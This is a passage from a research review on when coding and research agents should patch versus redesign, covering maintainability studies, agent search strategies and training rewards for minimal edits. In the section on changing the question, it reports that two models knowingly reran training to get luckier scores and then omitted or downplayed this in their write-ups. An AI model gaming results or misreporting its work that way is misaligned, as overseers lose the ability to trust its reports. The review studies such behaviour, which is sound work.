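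In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that agent code can be harder for agents to change later, even when it passes its tests. They removed the bodies of the functions that a later task would change, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. Agents then attempted the later task on both the agent's version and the original. They did worse on the agent's version in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The average loss was 4.1 points for bug fixes and 8.2 for refactoring.

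The two studies may disagree because Patel and colleagues used older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The choice of later tasks may also have contributed, since a flaw in a function matters more when a later task changes that function. Patel and colleagues' later tasks always involved the functions that the agent had rewritten, whereas more than a quarter of Pan and colleagues' later tasks were unrelated to the earlier ones.

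Both studies found that standard measures of complexity did not explain which later tasks failed. In Patel and colleagues' data, changes to how a function checks its input or handles errors were a better clue. Suppose the original date function in the shop stops with an error when an order has no delivery time, and the agent's version returns an empty date. Every existing test passes, but months later somebody adds a page that relies on the error, and customers see a blank where the date should be. The broad input checks that models tend to add can therefore cause problems long after the review.

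### A patch that failed two tasks later

One of Pan and colleagues' cases closely resembles the choice in the shop. An agent had to make parse_crontab, a scheduling library, work with Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, replaced `xrange` only in the function the task concerned, whereas the developer defined the missing name once for the whole file.

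Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. By the third task, the project had gained more code that used `xrange`. This code worked in the developer's version, but in the agent's version eight of ten tests failed with an undefined-name error in code unrelated to the new task.

This is the failure that supporters of redesign predict, and it shows how a patch can cause errors in later code. But the comparison is biased against the patch, because the later code came from a project where the shared definition existed. Developers working on the agent's version would have hit the error the first time they typed `xrange`, and would probably have used the newer name instead.

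The location of an earlier change mattered more than its size. Agents building on their own code did better and used fewer tokens when their earlier work had already touched functions that the next task needed. This mildly supports preparatory refactoring, but Pan and colleagues could identify those functions only afterwards, and an agent would have to guess them in advance.

### Carrying out a redesign and choosing one

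Agents are much better at carrying out a redesign than at identifying which one is needed. *CodeTaste* (2026) collected 100 large refactorings that developers made in popular GitHub projects. Agents given a detailed description of the refactoring produced results that agreed with the developers' by up to 70%. Agreement fell below 8% when the agents had to identify the refactoring themselves.

Code can usually be improved in more than one sensible way, so some of the refactorings counted as wrong may have been fine. Still, an owner who asks an agent to "improve the date handling" will probably not get the redesign they would have chosen. Agents are better at specific requests, such as making the date function require a time zone and updating every page that calls it. The employee in the shop doesn't know enough to write such a request, so the agent should propose the structural change and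 let somebody who knows the code approve it.

Even with a clear target, an agent has to find every place that needs to change. *RefactorPlatform* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which a system sees only a small part of the project at a time and so proposes a change but misses some of the places that need it. In the shop, this is a reason to make the time zone required as the last step. Any page the agent missed will then fail as soon as a test opens it, instead of quietly showing the wrong date.

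### Refactorings that change behaviour

A refactoring can pass every test and still change what the program does. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, looked for such changes with differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new versions on generated inputs and compares the results. They asked six models to simplify or speed up 364 short Python programs, and to return a program unchanged if they couldn't improve it safely. They tested each pair of versions on 1,000 or 2,000 inputs.

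Dristi and Dwyer analysed 3,538 refactorings. Depending on the model, between 19% and 35% of the refactorings behaved differently from the original code on at least one input. Refactorings meant to simplify code were no safer than those meant to speed it up. Of the 933 faulty refactorings, 202 passed all the tests that came with the program, or about 6% of all the refactorings analysed.

These rates are too old to apply to current agents. The models included CodeLlama and GPT-4o, they had one attempt each, and they couldn't run code. But most of the programs were single functions, and the models made more mistakes on the longer ones. The finding about the tests is still relevant, because they missed about a fifth of the faults even in programs this simple. The benchmark with the most tests per program missed slightly more than the others, so adding more tests of the same kind might not have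 helped.

Fuzzing suits the first step of the shop's redesign, in which the agent adds an optional time-zone setting that no page uses yet. The agent can generate thousands of delivery times, including some around midnight and the clock changes, and every date should be the same as before the change. Any difference means the refactoring has gone wrong.

Migrations to another language or build tool are also harder to check, because the old program already passes its tests. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) notes that an agent could get a perfect score by leaving the project untouched. It therefore checks that the migration took place before running the tests. Six other agents then get an hour each to look for inputs on which the two versions differ. A team could use a similar procedure for its own migrations, though it would take several more hours of agent time.

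### Rewrites of real products

Companies have already used agents to rewrite their software, without waiting for benchmarks. Bun's move to Rust, for which Sumner mostly used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, has the best-documented cost and later faults. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a larger rewrite, which produced 800,000 lines of Rust for the software that runs GitHub's coding agent. Toub says a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

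Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes rewriting the interface through which customers' programs reach Claude so that it would use less computing power. Claude wrote a first version of the central part in about a week. Getting it right was harder because users of a live service come to depend on quirks that no test covers. The team therefore used the running Python version, rather than the test suite, as the standard, and teams of Claude agents tracked down and fixed the differences.

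Google used the same principle when it translated giflib, an old C library for reading GIF images, into Rust. Memory errors are easy to make in C. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the Rust version stayed compatible and ran as fast as the original, but the translation needed continuing human oversight.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) adds Shopify, X and Discord to the list of companies that have recently rewritten large products or begun to. These examples are good evidence that rewriting has become more attractive, but we can learn little from them about how often rewrites succeed, since companies rarely publish articles about the ones they abandon. GitHub, Anthropic and Google also sell the kind of AI they used.

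A redesign that is meant to change behaviour can't be checked against the old program in this way. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) reports such a redesign in a 717,725-line application. The code had always relied on a screen panel staying open while an AI request was running. Abenhaïm wanted users to be able to close the panel and later return to find the same answer still arriving, with nothing lost or repeated. So much of the code relied on the panel staying open that Abenhaïm thought removing this dependence step by step was practically impossible.

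An agent did it from a written specification, changing 189 files. No existing test described the new behaviour, and no person reviewed the code. Abenhaïm considers the result a success. It shows that an agent can carry out a deep redesign at least once, for an owner who knew exactly what the program should do afterwards. But Abenhaïm also chose the task and ran the agent, so it would be unwise to infer that teams can skip review.

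These projects all date from 2026. Nobody yet knows whether the new versions will be easier to change than the old ones, the benefit that would justify a redesign in the shop.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies gives matched agents the same fault, has one group patch it and the other redesign the structure, and follows both through later changes. Pan and colleagues come closest, but they compare agents with developers, and both groups sometimes patch and sometimes redesign. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) puts two architectures through a series of changes by agents and finds that prompt wording affects code structure more in one than in the other. But both architectures exist from the start, so nobody has to convert one into the other. *FrontierRefactor* (2026) covers newer models, including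 Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but its 60 tasks are about making programs faster.

The missing experiment could start with faults like the one in the shop, where a local fix and a structural fix both work. Researchers would randomly assign copies of an agent to make one fix or the other, then give fresh agents the same ten or so later changes to make to each version. The results would have to include failed redesigns, because a team that chooses to redesign also risks failure. Researchers should also record how long people spend reviewing each version, and have developers make some of the later changes. Patel and colleagues left out human maintainers because recruiting enough of them was impractical, so the current evidence is almost entirely about how agents handle code written by agents.

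Each fault would need several runs, because two sets of attempts at the same first task in Pan and colleagues' study differed by 1.8 percentage points even though they started from identical code.

The result could depend on which later changes are chosen. The redesign can save work on changes that involve delivery dates, but not on a new payment method or a different logo. Researchers could vary the share of changes that involve delivery dates and report the point at which the redesign does better than patching. They should also write some of the changes themselves, since changes taken from a project's real history would favour the structure its developers chose, as happened with `xrange`.

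## When research agents should adjust a method and when they should replace it

In research, a patch is a new setting or a repaired run, and a redesign is a new method or a new question. Unlike a software team, which rarely builds both to compare them, a research agent can often run both versions of an experiment, keep the better one and delete the other.

### A model that has stopped improving

Suppose the shop wants to predict which deliveries will fail because nobody is home. It has trained a model on the delivery hour, weekday and parcel size of past orders. The model's accuracy on validation data (orders held back from training) has been stuck at 81% for a week, and the employee asks an agent to improve it. The agent could tune the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each training step, or replace the data pipeline, the code that turns stored orders into training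 examples.

If the agent suspects the learning rate, it should first train the model briefly at five different rates on a tenth of the orders. It should also run the current setting several times with different random seeds. If those runs differ by half a point, a gain of 0.3 points is weak evidence that a new rate is better. The best rate in a short run can do worse in a long one, so the agent should confirm it with a full run.

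If the agent suspects the data, it should check whether the inputs contain enough information to do better. One way is to group orders with identical inputs and see whether their outcomes differ. The shop's pipeline takes the hour from the UTC time. Suppose 100 parcels of the same size arrived at 6 p.m. UTC on winter Tuesdays. Fifty went to London, where it was 6 p.m. and 45 customers were at home. The other 50 went to Los Angeles, where it was 10 a.m. and 20 customers were at home. The model receives the same inputs for all 100, so whatever its learning rate, it can do no better than predict that every customer is at home, which is right 65 times. With local times, it could predict that only the London customers are at home and be right 75 times.

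This check works only with few inputs, because with many, hardly any two orders match. In that case, the agent could add local times to a tenth of the orders and train on that sample with and without the times. This would test the redesign's main idea in about an hour, before anyone spends days on a new pipeline.

| Result of the cheap tests | Sensible next step |
|---|---|
| Accuracy varies a lot with the learning rate | Tune the learning rate |
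| Accuracy hardly varies, and orders with identical inputs have different outcomes | Correct or add inputs |
| Accuracy keeps rising as the agent trains on more orders | Collect more orders |
| Identical runs differ as much as runs with different settings | Get a larger validation set before changing anything |

### How AIDE chooses its next step

Many research agents don't decide this case by case, because their designers built the choice into the harness. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe an agent that writes machine-learning programs, and *MLE-World* (2026) calls it the base of most later agents of this kind. AIDE stores every program it has written in a tree, in which each branch leads from a program to a revised version of it. The language model writes the code, but a fixed rule picks the next step:

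```text
too few first drafts so far?                  draft a new program
a broken program, not yet past the limit
on repair attempts?                           debug it
otherwise                                     improve the best working program
```

The model drafts by outlining a plan and writing a complete program from scratch. It debugs by reading the error messages and repairing the fault while keeping the same approach. It improves a program by making exactly one change, such as switching to another training algorithm, so that any difference in the score comes from that change.

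*Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) examines AIDE runs of 30 programs, of which the first five were drafts. After that, this version of AIDE chose at random between debugging a broken program and improving a working one. It wrote another draft only if every program was broken. Otherwise, it used the remaining 25 programs to repair or refine the first five ideas.

This rule makes the agent ambitious at the beginning and cautious afterwards, whatever the problem. In the shop, the agent could still discover local times late in a run, because AIDE counts changes to data preparation as improvements. It would have trouble with two changes that only help together. Suppose adding local times lowers accuracy unless the agent also trains the model for longer. When the agent adds them and the score falls, it follows the rule and returns to the previous best program, so it never tries the longer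 training.

### Breadth, depth and diversity

Researchers have varied these rules mainly on MLE-bench, a set of 75 tasks from the competition website Kaggle, where an agent earns a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entries. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) separated the rule that selects a program from the prompts that tell the model how to change it. More elaborate selection rules, which sometimes return to weaker programs, did not help much with AIDE's prompts. On 22 of the tasks, the share of attempts that won a medal rose from 39.6% to 47.7% with new prompts and the best selection rule.

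Under one of the new prompts, the agent proposes a minimal idea when it has made fewer than two attempts from the same starting point, and an advanced one after five. The agent therefore tries small changes before large ones. The medal figures reflect this prompt combined with several other changes, so they can't show how much the prompt contributed.

In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025), the question is how varied the first ideas should be. The researchers analysed 11,000 runs and recorded which type of model each of the first drafts, at most five per run, planned to use. They measured variety as entropy:

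```text
H = −Σ p · log₂(p)
```

Here *p* is the share of drafts that use a given type. An agent that always proposes decision trees has an entropy of 0, and one that proposes four types equally often has an entropy of 2. Agents with more varied drafts won more medals. The stronger language models averaged 3.5 model types in their first five drafts, and the weaker ones averaged 2.8.

Stronger models could have more varied ideas without winning more medals because of them, so Audran-Reiss and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they removed the prompts that encouraged variety and told the agent to propose similar ideas. The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points with one selection rule and 8.4 with another, which is good evidence that a narrow start does harm. However, they also removed the instruction to move from minimal to advanced ideas, and that instruction may help for reasons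 other than variety. They didn't test whether more variety than usual would help.

Two versions of a later benchmark gave different results on whether broad exploration helps. *FML-bench* (2025), with eight research problems, reports that agents that explored broadly did better. *FML-bench* (2026), with 18 tasks and more control over differences between agents, finds no significant link between the variety of an agent's solutions and its final result. A simple agent that always improved its best program nearly matched the best tree-search agent, and both did much better than the other four. Agents that settled on a direction early tended to get better final results.

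The 2026 version suggests that an agent should keep improving its best program when many small changes would help, and search more widely when few would. An agent that began with small improvements and broadened its search when progress stalled did better than the other six. Its designers had based it on results from the same benchmark, so this needs confirmation on other benchmarks, but the rule makes sense for the shop. In the first days of the project, almost any change to the model might have helped. After a week at 81%, the agent has reason to question the data.

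### Starting afresh or building on earlier work

An agent with more computing power can try several approaches at once. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) compared ways to use the extra power on 30 Kaggle competitions. Some agents wrote every solution from scratch, and others revised or combined earlier ones. The table shows the average percentile rank, roughly the share of human competitors that the agent beat.

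| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU, builds on earlier solutions | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight GPUs, always starts afresh | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Eight GPUs, builds on earlier solutions | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| As above, but agents score their own solutions | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Fresh starts did fairly well for a few hours and then levelled off. By the third day, always starting afresh on eight GPUs was hardly ahead of building on earlier work with one GPU. The averages have standard errors of about four points, so the gap between the second and third rows is clearer at 72 hours than at three hours.

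Building on earlier work doesn't have to mean always revising the best solution. In AIRA2, the chance of choosing a solution depends on its rank:

```text
chance of choosing rank r  ∝  (N − r + 1)^(1/T)
```

*N* is the number of solutions, and *T* sets how often the agent chooses lower-ranked ones. With ten solutions and *T* at 0.2, the value used in these experiments, the agent revises the best solution 45% of the time and the second best 27% of the time. It chooses one of the bottom five only 2% of the time. In the shop example, the agent would still revise the program with local times a few times after a disappointing first result, unless it ranked near the bottom.

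Hambardzumyan and colleagues also dropped the fixed prompts for drafting, debugging and improving, and let the agent decide what to do at each step, such as inspecting the data or tuning settings. This added 5.5 points after three hours but only 2.3 after 72 hours. The first step seems to matter most when time is short, since an agent with three days can recover from a bad one.

### Agents that keep their first idea

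Research agents that are free to replace a method don't necessarily do so. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results as it would an employee's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make them poor judges of when to start again.

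This looks like the opposite of action bias, the tendency of coding agents to change code that is already correct. But both could come from accepting the first plausible result, whether a needless repair or a mediocre experiment. The study covers only a few tasks from one organisation, so it can't show how common the habit is.

Other work also finds research agents conservative. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compares several ways of generating research proposals. The systems built to carry out whole projects had the most feasible ideas, but one of them, The AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4, had the least original. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), the agent MLE-STAR counters the habit of choosing familiar, outdated models by searching the web before it drafts anything. It then decides what to refine through ablation, removing parts of a program one at a time to see how much each matters.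 An agent in the shop could test the hour of delivery this way. If removing it barely affects accuracy, even though people are at home more in the evening, something is probably wrong with how the pipeline records it.

An agent also shouldn't judge a new method by its first few runs. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique that would match SDPO, a technique from a recent paper neither had seen, which trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol achieved at most 15% of SDPO's gain at equal training time, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none. The newer Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper in training, began to implement SDPO itself but gave up after several bad results. It abandoned a method that was known to work, presumably because its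 own version didn't work yet. This evidence comes from only one task.

### When failed experiments are expensive

The usual argument for ambitious research is that a failed experiment does no lasting harm. Suppose a new pipeline has a one-in-five chance of raising the shop model's accuracy by four points, and otherwise lowers it by three. If the shop had to keep the result, it would lose 1.6 points on average. An agent that can discard failures gains 0.8 points on average, since it keeps the old pipeline four times out of five. If tuning the learning rate reliably gains 0.3 points, trying the new pipeline has the higher average gain, even though it will probably fail.

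The choice also depends on how many runs the agent has. If a new pipeline takes ten runs to get working, and ten runs of tuning would gain one point, an agent with only ten runs should tune. With 20 it can do both. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that when training takes hours, an agent running one experiment at a time can test only about one to 20 solutions a day. *MLE-World* proposes a model that predicts the results of experiments, which could save some of those runs. But its predictions would probably be least reliable for unfamiliar methods, where an agent most needs help.

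A small budget also favours depth over breadth. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared one GPU with eight at the same total GPU time. The eight were slightly behind at first, because they used that early time to build up a varied set of solutions, but they were 3.1 points ahead after 24 GPU-hours and 7.5 points ahead after 144.

To discard failures, an agent also has to recognise them. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 20 runs of a useless method will score about 0.9 points above the average by luck, and this gap grows with more runs. In experiments by Toledo and colleagues, agents had often written a better program than the one they submitted. Choosing each final program by its score on the hidden test data, instead of its validation score, would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points.

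Hambardzumyan and colleagues traced much of this problem to unreliable scoring. When agents scored their own solutions, a lucky split of the data or a bug in the scoring code could make a bad solution look excellent, and later solutions built on it. The researchers fixed the validation data in advance, hid the answers from the agents, and scored solutions in a separate program. Results kept improving for three days with these safeguards, but stopped improving after the first day without them.

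The argument for ambition is weaker still when other people use the code. Suppose the shop's sales forecasts use the same data pipeline. If the agent replaces the pipeline in place, the forecasts change too, and deleting the experiment doesn't reverse any purchasing decision somebody has already made, so the agent should work on a copy. Even then, colleagues can't compare results from the new pipeline with last month's, so the agent has to rerun the old model on the same orders, which uses more of the budget.

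### Changing the question without saying so

A new pipeline can also change what the accuracy figure measures. Suppose the model is right about 8,100 of 10,000 validation orders, or 81%. The new pipeline needs a time zone for every order, so it drops 1,000 orders with incomplete addresses. The model had been right about only 540 of those. It is now right about 7,560 of the remaining 9,000, so reported accuracy rises to 84% although no prediction has changed.

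The agent may not have meant to mislead anyone, since dropping incomplete records is common when preparing data. But the employee asked for better predictions on all orders and would assume that the 84% covers all of them. The agent should report the old and new models' accuracy on the original 10,000 orders, using a fallback prediction for the incomplete ones, and say how many orders lack a time zone.

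Agents sometimes make such changes knowingly. In Epoch AI's test with SDPO, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. In effect, this changed the question from whether a method works better to how high it can score by luck. Their recorded reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 even wrote that the only purpose of its extra runs was to find a luckier saved version of the model. In its write-up, it disclosed these runs briefly and for only some of the measures, while Sol's write-up left them out entirely. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were.

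The choice of measure made a large difference even without the reruns. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous measure. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time. An agent that reports only the first figure is assuming, without saying so, that training time doesn't matter.

Sometimes the agent should propose a different measure. If 80% of the shop's deliveries succeed, a model that predicts success every time has an accuracy of 80%, so the stalled model at 81% has learned almost nothing useful. A better target would be the share of failed deliveries it catches, together with the number of false alarms it raises. Tuning the learning rate for another week to reach 82% would follow the request but waste computing time. The agent should explain this to the employee before it switches, because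 the employee may know something that affects the choice, such as how much the courier charges for a second attempt. It should also keep reporting accuracy alongside the new measure.

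## Training agents to keep to the right scope

Instructions can make an agent more careful about scope, but somebody has to write them, and they often reduce one kind of error while increasing another. It would be better if models learned good judgement about scope in training. But most published methods for training coding agents just reward a patch that passes the tests.

### What ordinary training rewards

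The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the KwaiKAT Team trained a commercial coding model. The team took changes that developers had merged into real projects, restored each project to its earlier state, and asked the agent to make the change. A patch counts as correct if it passes both the tests that fail without the change and the tests that check that existing features still work. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses software tasks from the same kind of source, and *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also train agents to resolve reported issues.

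An agent can't succeed at such a task by leaving the code alone, because at least one test would still fail. The training doesn't penalize extra edits unless they break a test. The agent also gets little practice at asking questions, since the KwaiKAT Team removed tasks with ambiguous or incomplete descriptions. The team also deleted the change history, which could reveal the solution, so the agent can't learn to look there for the reasons behind odd code. These choices make sense for teaching an agent to write working code, but they leave out much of what it would need to know in the shop.

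Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents often edit code that somebody has already fixed, and they think this kind of training is the likely cause. That is an inference, because they tested finished models and didn't train any on a different mix of tasks.

Rewarding only correctness can cause over-editing, at least in small models. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models this way to repair short programs. The models repaired more programs as training went on, but their edits also grew, until the number of changed lines exceeded 60% of the program's original length.

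Larger agents may not develop the same habit. The newer agents that Goel and colleagues studied wrote code that was about as necessary as developers' code, though their training may have rewarded more than passing tests. When the KwaiKAT Team selects runs for the model to learn from, for example, it also scores each patch on how small it is and how well it follows the project's conventions. Ordinary training can also teach agents to examine the code more before editing it. In *CodeMidas* (2026), the average number of reads and searches before an agent's first edit rose from 27 to 40 during reinforcement learning.

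### Rewarding smaller repairs

Zhu and colleagues tested whether training could make a model's repairs smaller. They put one to ten errors into each of 4,141 correct programs and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to repair them.

They compared four methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the known minimal repair. In a variant, it wrote eight repairs for each program and learned from the three smallest that worked. In preference training, it learned to prefer the smallest working repair to the largest. In reinforcement learning, it wrote 16 repairs for each program and received a reward for each:

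```text
working repair:  reward = 0.1 − excess edit
failed repair:   reward = −0.2
```

As before, the excess edit is how much more of the program the model changes than the known fix does. Suppose one token in a 100-token function is wrong.

| Repair | Excess edit | Reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the wrong token | 0 | 0.10 | +0.20 |
| Corrects it and replaces 15 others | 0.15 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
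| Corrects it and replaces 35 others | 0.35 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Fails the tests | – | −0.20 | −0.10 |

The last column matters because this method compares each repair's reward with the average reward for repairs to the same program. That average would be −0.10 if these four were the only repairs. Training therefore encourages the second repair, even though its reward is negative, and discourages the third more strongly than the repair that fails.

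A working repair scores lower than a failed one whenever its excess is above 0.3. A customer waiting for a correct returns page would prefer the working repair. The ranking is defensible in this experiment only because a much smaller working repair always exists.

Zhu and colleagues then tested the trained models on 400 programs with familiar kinds of error and on programs with 20 kinds of error that had not appeared in training, such as swapping `min` and `max`. They also used LiveCodeBench, on which the model scored 32.6% before training, to check whether training had damaged general coding ability.

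| Training method | Repaired, familiar errors | Repaired, unfamiliar errors | Excess edit, unfamiliar errors | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.932 | 0.458 | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuning on its own smallest repairs | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 0.752 | 0.787 | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.050 | 33.2% |

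Supervised fine-tuning mostly taught the model to reverse the errors it had seen. Its excess on unfamiliar errors was tiny, but that figure covers only the 46% of programs it repaired. Preference training and reinforcement learning came within two repaired programs of each other out of 400, but reinforcement learning left about half as much excess. Reinforcement learning was also the only method that did not lower the LiveCodeBench score.

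In a second experiment, with exactly one error per program, reinforcement learning reduced the excess from 0.089 in the untrained model to 0.024. The share of programs repaired barely changed, from 74.5% to 75.3%. Zhu and colleagues got similar results by training only a small set of added weights, and they conclude that minimal editing is more a preference than a new skill.

The preference carried over to real Java bugs, each confined to one method. The 4-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, and a 14-billion-parameter model's fell from 0.105 to 0.074. The share of bugs repaired also fell slightly, from 7.4% to 7.0% for the smaller model and from 14.9% to 14.5% for the larger. Because both models repaired so few bugs, these results are weak evidence about how a strong agent would behave after the same training.

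### A milder penalty

Ke and colleagues also penalise large edits, but in their method a working repair always earns more than a failed one:

```text
working repair:  reward = 1 − 0.05 · σ(z)
failed repair:   reward = 0
```

Here *z* is how many standard deviations the edit is above the average size of the working repairs for that program, and σ converts this to a number between 0 and 1. A repair of average size gets a reward of 0.975, and even a very large one gets at least 0.95. The penalty applies only when at least 80% of the attempts at a program work. If they all work, their rewards differ only because of edit size, so even a small penalty can guide the model.

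To get enough training examples, Ke and colleagues had the model insert bugs into correct programs and kept the four most varied faulty versions of each. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on Python and on Verilog, a language for designing chips. A repair counts as small if it changes no more lines than the known fix.

| Training | Python: works | Python: works and is small | Verilog: works | Verilog: works and is small |
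|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Rewards correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Also penalises large edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

The penalty removed nearly all of the over-editing on Verilog without reducing the number of working repairs. The 80% threshold seems less important than the design suggests, because applying the penalty from the start gave almost the same results on Python (90.7% and 81.7%). A penalty five times larger reduced working repairs to 88.8%. So a team that wants smaller edits probably doesn't need to rank bulky working repairs below failures.

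### Learning what to copy

*PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changes supervised fine-tuning instead. Fine-tuning on corrected programs normally gives the model no signal about which parts were already right. PAFT compares the faulty and corrected versions and gives double weight to the tokens they share, so the model learns to copy those parts. It also trains the model on small repairs before large ones.

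In one Java bug, a loop stopped at the first unsuitable option instead of skipping to the next, and the fix was to replace `break` with `continue`. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model made this change but also added an unnecessary check for empty text, whereas after PAFT it changed only that one word.

After training with PAFT, one of the three models repaired 10.1% of Java bugs at the first attempt, compared with 6.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, and its average edit fell from 93.5 to 80.7 characters. When the shared tokens had four times the normal weight, the model repaired only 8.2%, probably because it had learned to copy code it should have changed. The model was given the faulty file in these tests, so it didn't have to choose between several places to make the correction.

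Goel and colleagues propose using a program to remove every edit that the tests don't need from an agent's successful runs before a model learns from them. They haven't trained a model this way, and their results show a risk of removing useful code. Using the tests alone, they classed 33% of the blocks of code in developers' patches as unneeded, compared with 3% when they also considered behaviour.

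The method could also turn a redesign into a patch. If the time zone in the shop's shared function is optional, the tests pass without the edits to the other five pages. The cleaning program would remove those edits, and the model would learn from an example in which the agent corrects only one page.

### When the right change is large

The main objection to these methods is that every task in the experiments can be solved with a small repair within one function or file. A model can do well on such tasks by learning to prefer small edits, without learning when they are appropriate. When Zhu and colleagues based the reward on edit size alone, their model still repaired 77.5% of the programs. They attribute this to their task design, in which a correct repair is also minimal.

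This training could therefore cause under-scoping, but none of the studies tested for it. LiveCodeBench wouldn't reveal it, because a model that restructures existing programs too rarely can still write new ones well.

Adding tasks whose correct solution is a large change wouldn't be enough if the reward stayed the same, because an agent could still get a higher reward by passing the tests with a smaller change than the correct one. Suppose the relevant shop code has 1,000 tokens, the redesign changes 80 and the patch changes 10, and both pass the tests. If the redesign is the known fix, the patch has an excess of 0.01 − 0.08, or −0.07. Its reward is therefore 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the redesign.

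Two changes would fix this. The reward could treat a negative excess as zero, and the tests could check every page the request covers, so that the patch fails. Both depend on somebody having decided what the request covers, and impact penalties have the same limitation.

### A proposal for matched requests

A training set could teach agents to choose between patching and re-architecting by giving them the same complaint in projects where different responses are right. This design is a proposal, and its scores are invented. In every version, an employee writes that the returns page shows the wrong delivery date.

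| What the agent can find in the project | Right response |
|---|---|
| A design note says that only the returns page uses local dates, because return deadlines depend on them | Patch the returns page |
| A design note says that every page, including the invoice, must show the customer's local date | Redesign the shared function |
| The notes and the change history don't settle which date the other pages should show | Ask |
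| A colleague corrected the returns page after the complaint, and the other pages are right as they are | Change nothing |

The agent can read files and run the program for free. Its score then depends on its first commitment, meaning its first edit, question or report that nothing needs changing, and on the result:

- It gets 0.2 if the first commitment suits the version.
- It gets 0.8 if the final code passes hidden tests written for that version. When the right response is to ask, these points count only if it asked.
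- It loses 0.5 for changing a date without good evidence that the date is wrong.
- It loses 0.6 for asking something that the project already answers.

The table shows the totals for agents that always respond the same way and make no programming mistakes. The average assumes each version is equally common.

| Habit | Patch is right | Redesign is right | Question is right | No change is right | Average |
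|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always patches | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.13 |
| Always redesigns | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.13 |
| Always asks, then follows the answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Never changes anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Chooses correctly each time | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

No fixed habit scores well, so the agent has to read the project to do better. Always asking is the best of the four habits, and an agent could learn it early in training and stop improving. The designers could prevent this by raising the penalty for needless questions, or by making the unclear version as rare as it is in the team's real work.

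The scores also determine how sure the agent should be before it acts without asking. Suppose it thinks the project either calls for a patch or doesn't settle the matter. With these scores, it should ask if the chance that the matter is unsettled is above 44%. If a wrong guess would overwrite stored delivery times, the designers could score that guess −3, and the agent should then ask if that chance is above 17%.

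Scoring the first commitment helps when an agent chooses well but programs badly. An agent that correctly starts a redesign and then misses a page still gets 0.2, while one that patches gets nothing. This share of the score should stay small because an agent could earn it by making a token edit to the shared function and then patching the returns page anyway. In the unclear version, the designers should also give credit to an agent that corrects the returns page at once and asks about the other five.

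The agent might learn superficial clues, much as Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuned model learned particular kinds of error. If every redesign in training came with a design note, the agent could learn to look for notes and ignore the history of the invoice page. The designers should therefore vary where the evidence appears, putting it in a note, the history, an old conversation or a test, and reserve at least one of these forms for evaluation.

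### Partial attempts

Several projects from 2026 have tried parts of this. The closest is a training experiment by Trinh and colleagues, in which the reward combines the share of gaps in a request that the agent asks about with the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%, so it can't score well by asking about everything. A 32-billion-parameter model learned to find more gaps, ask more relevant questions and solve more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database work. But every task had at least three gaps, so the agent never practised on a request that needed no questions.

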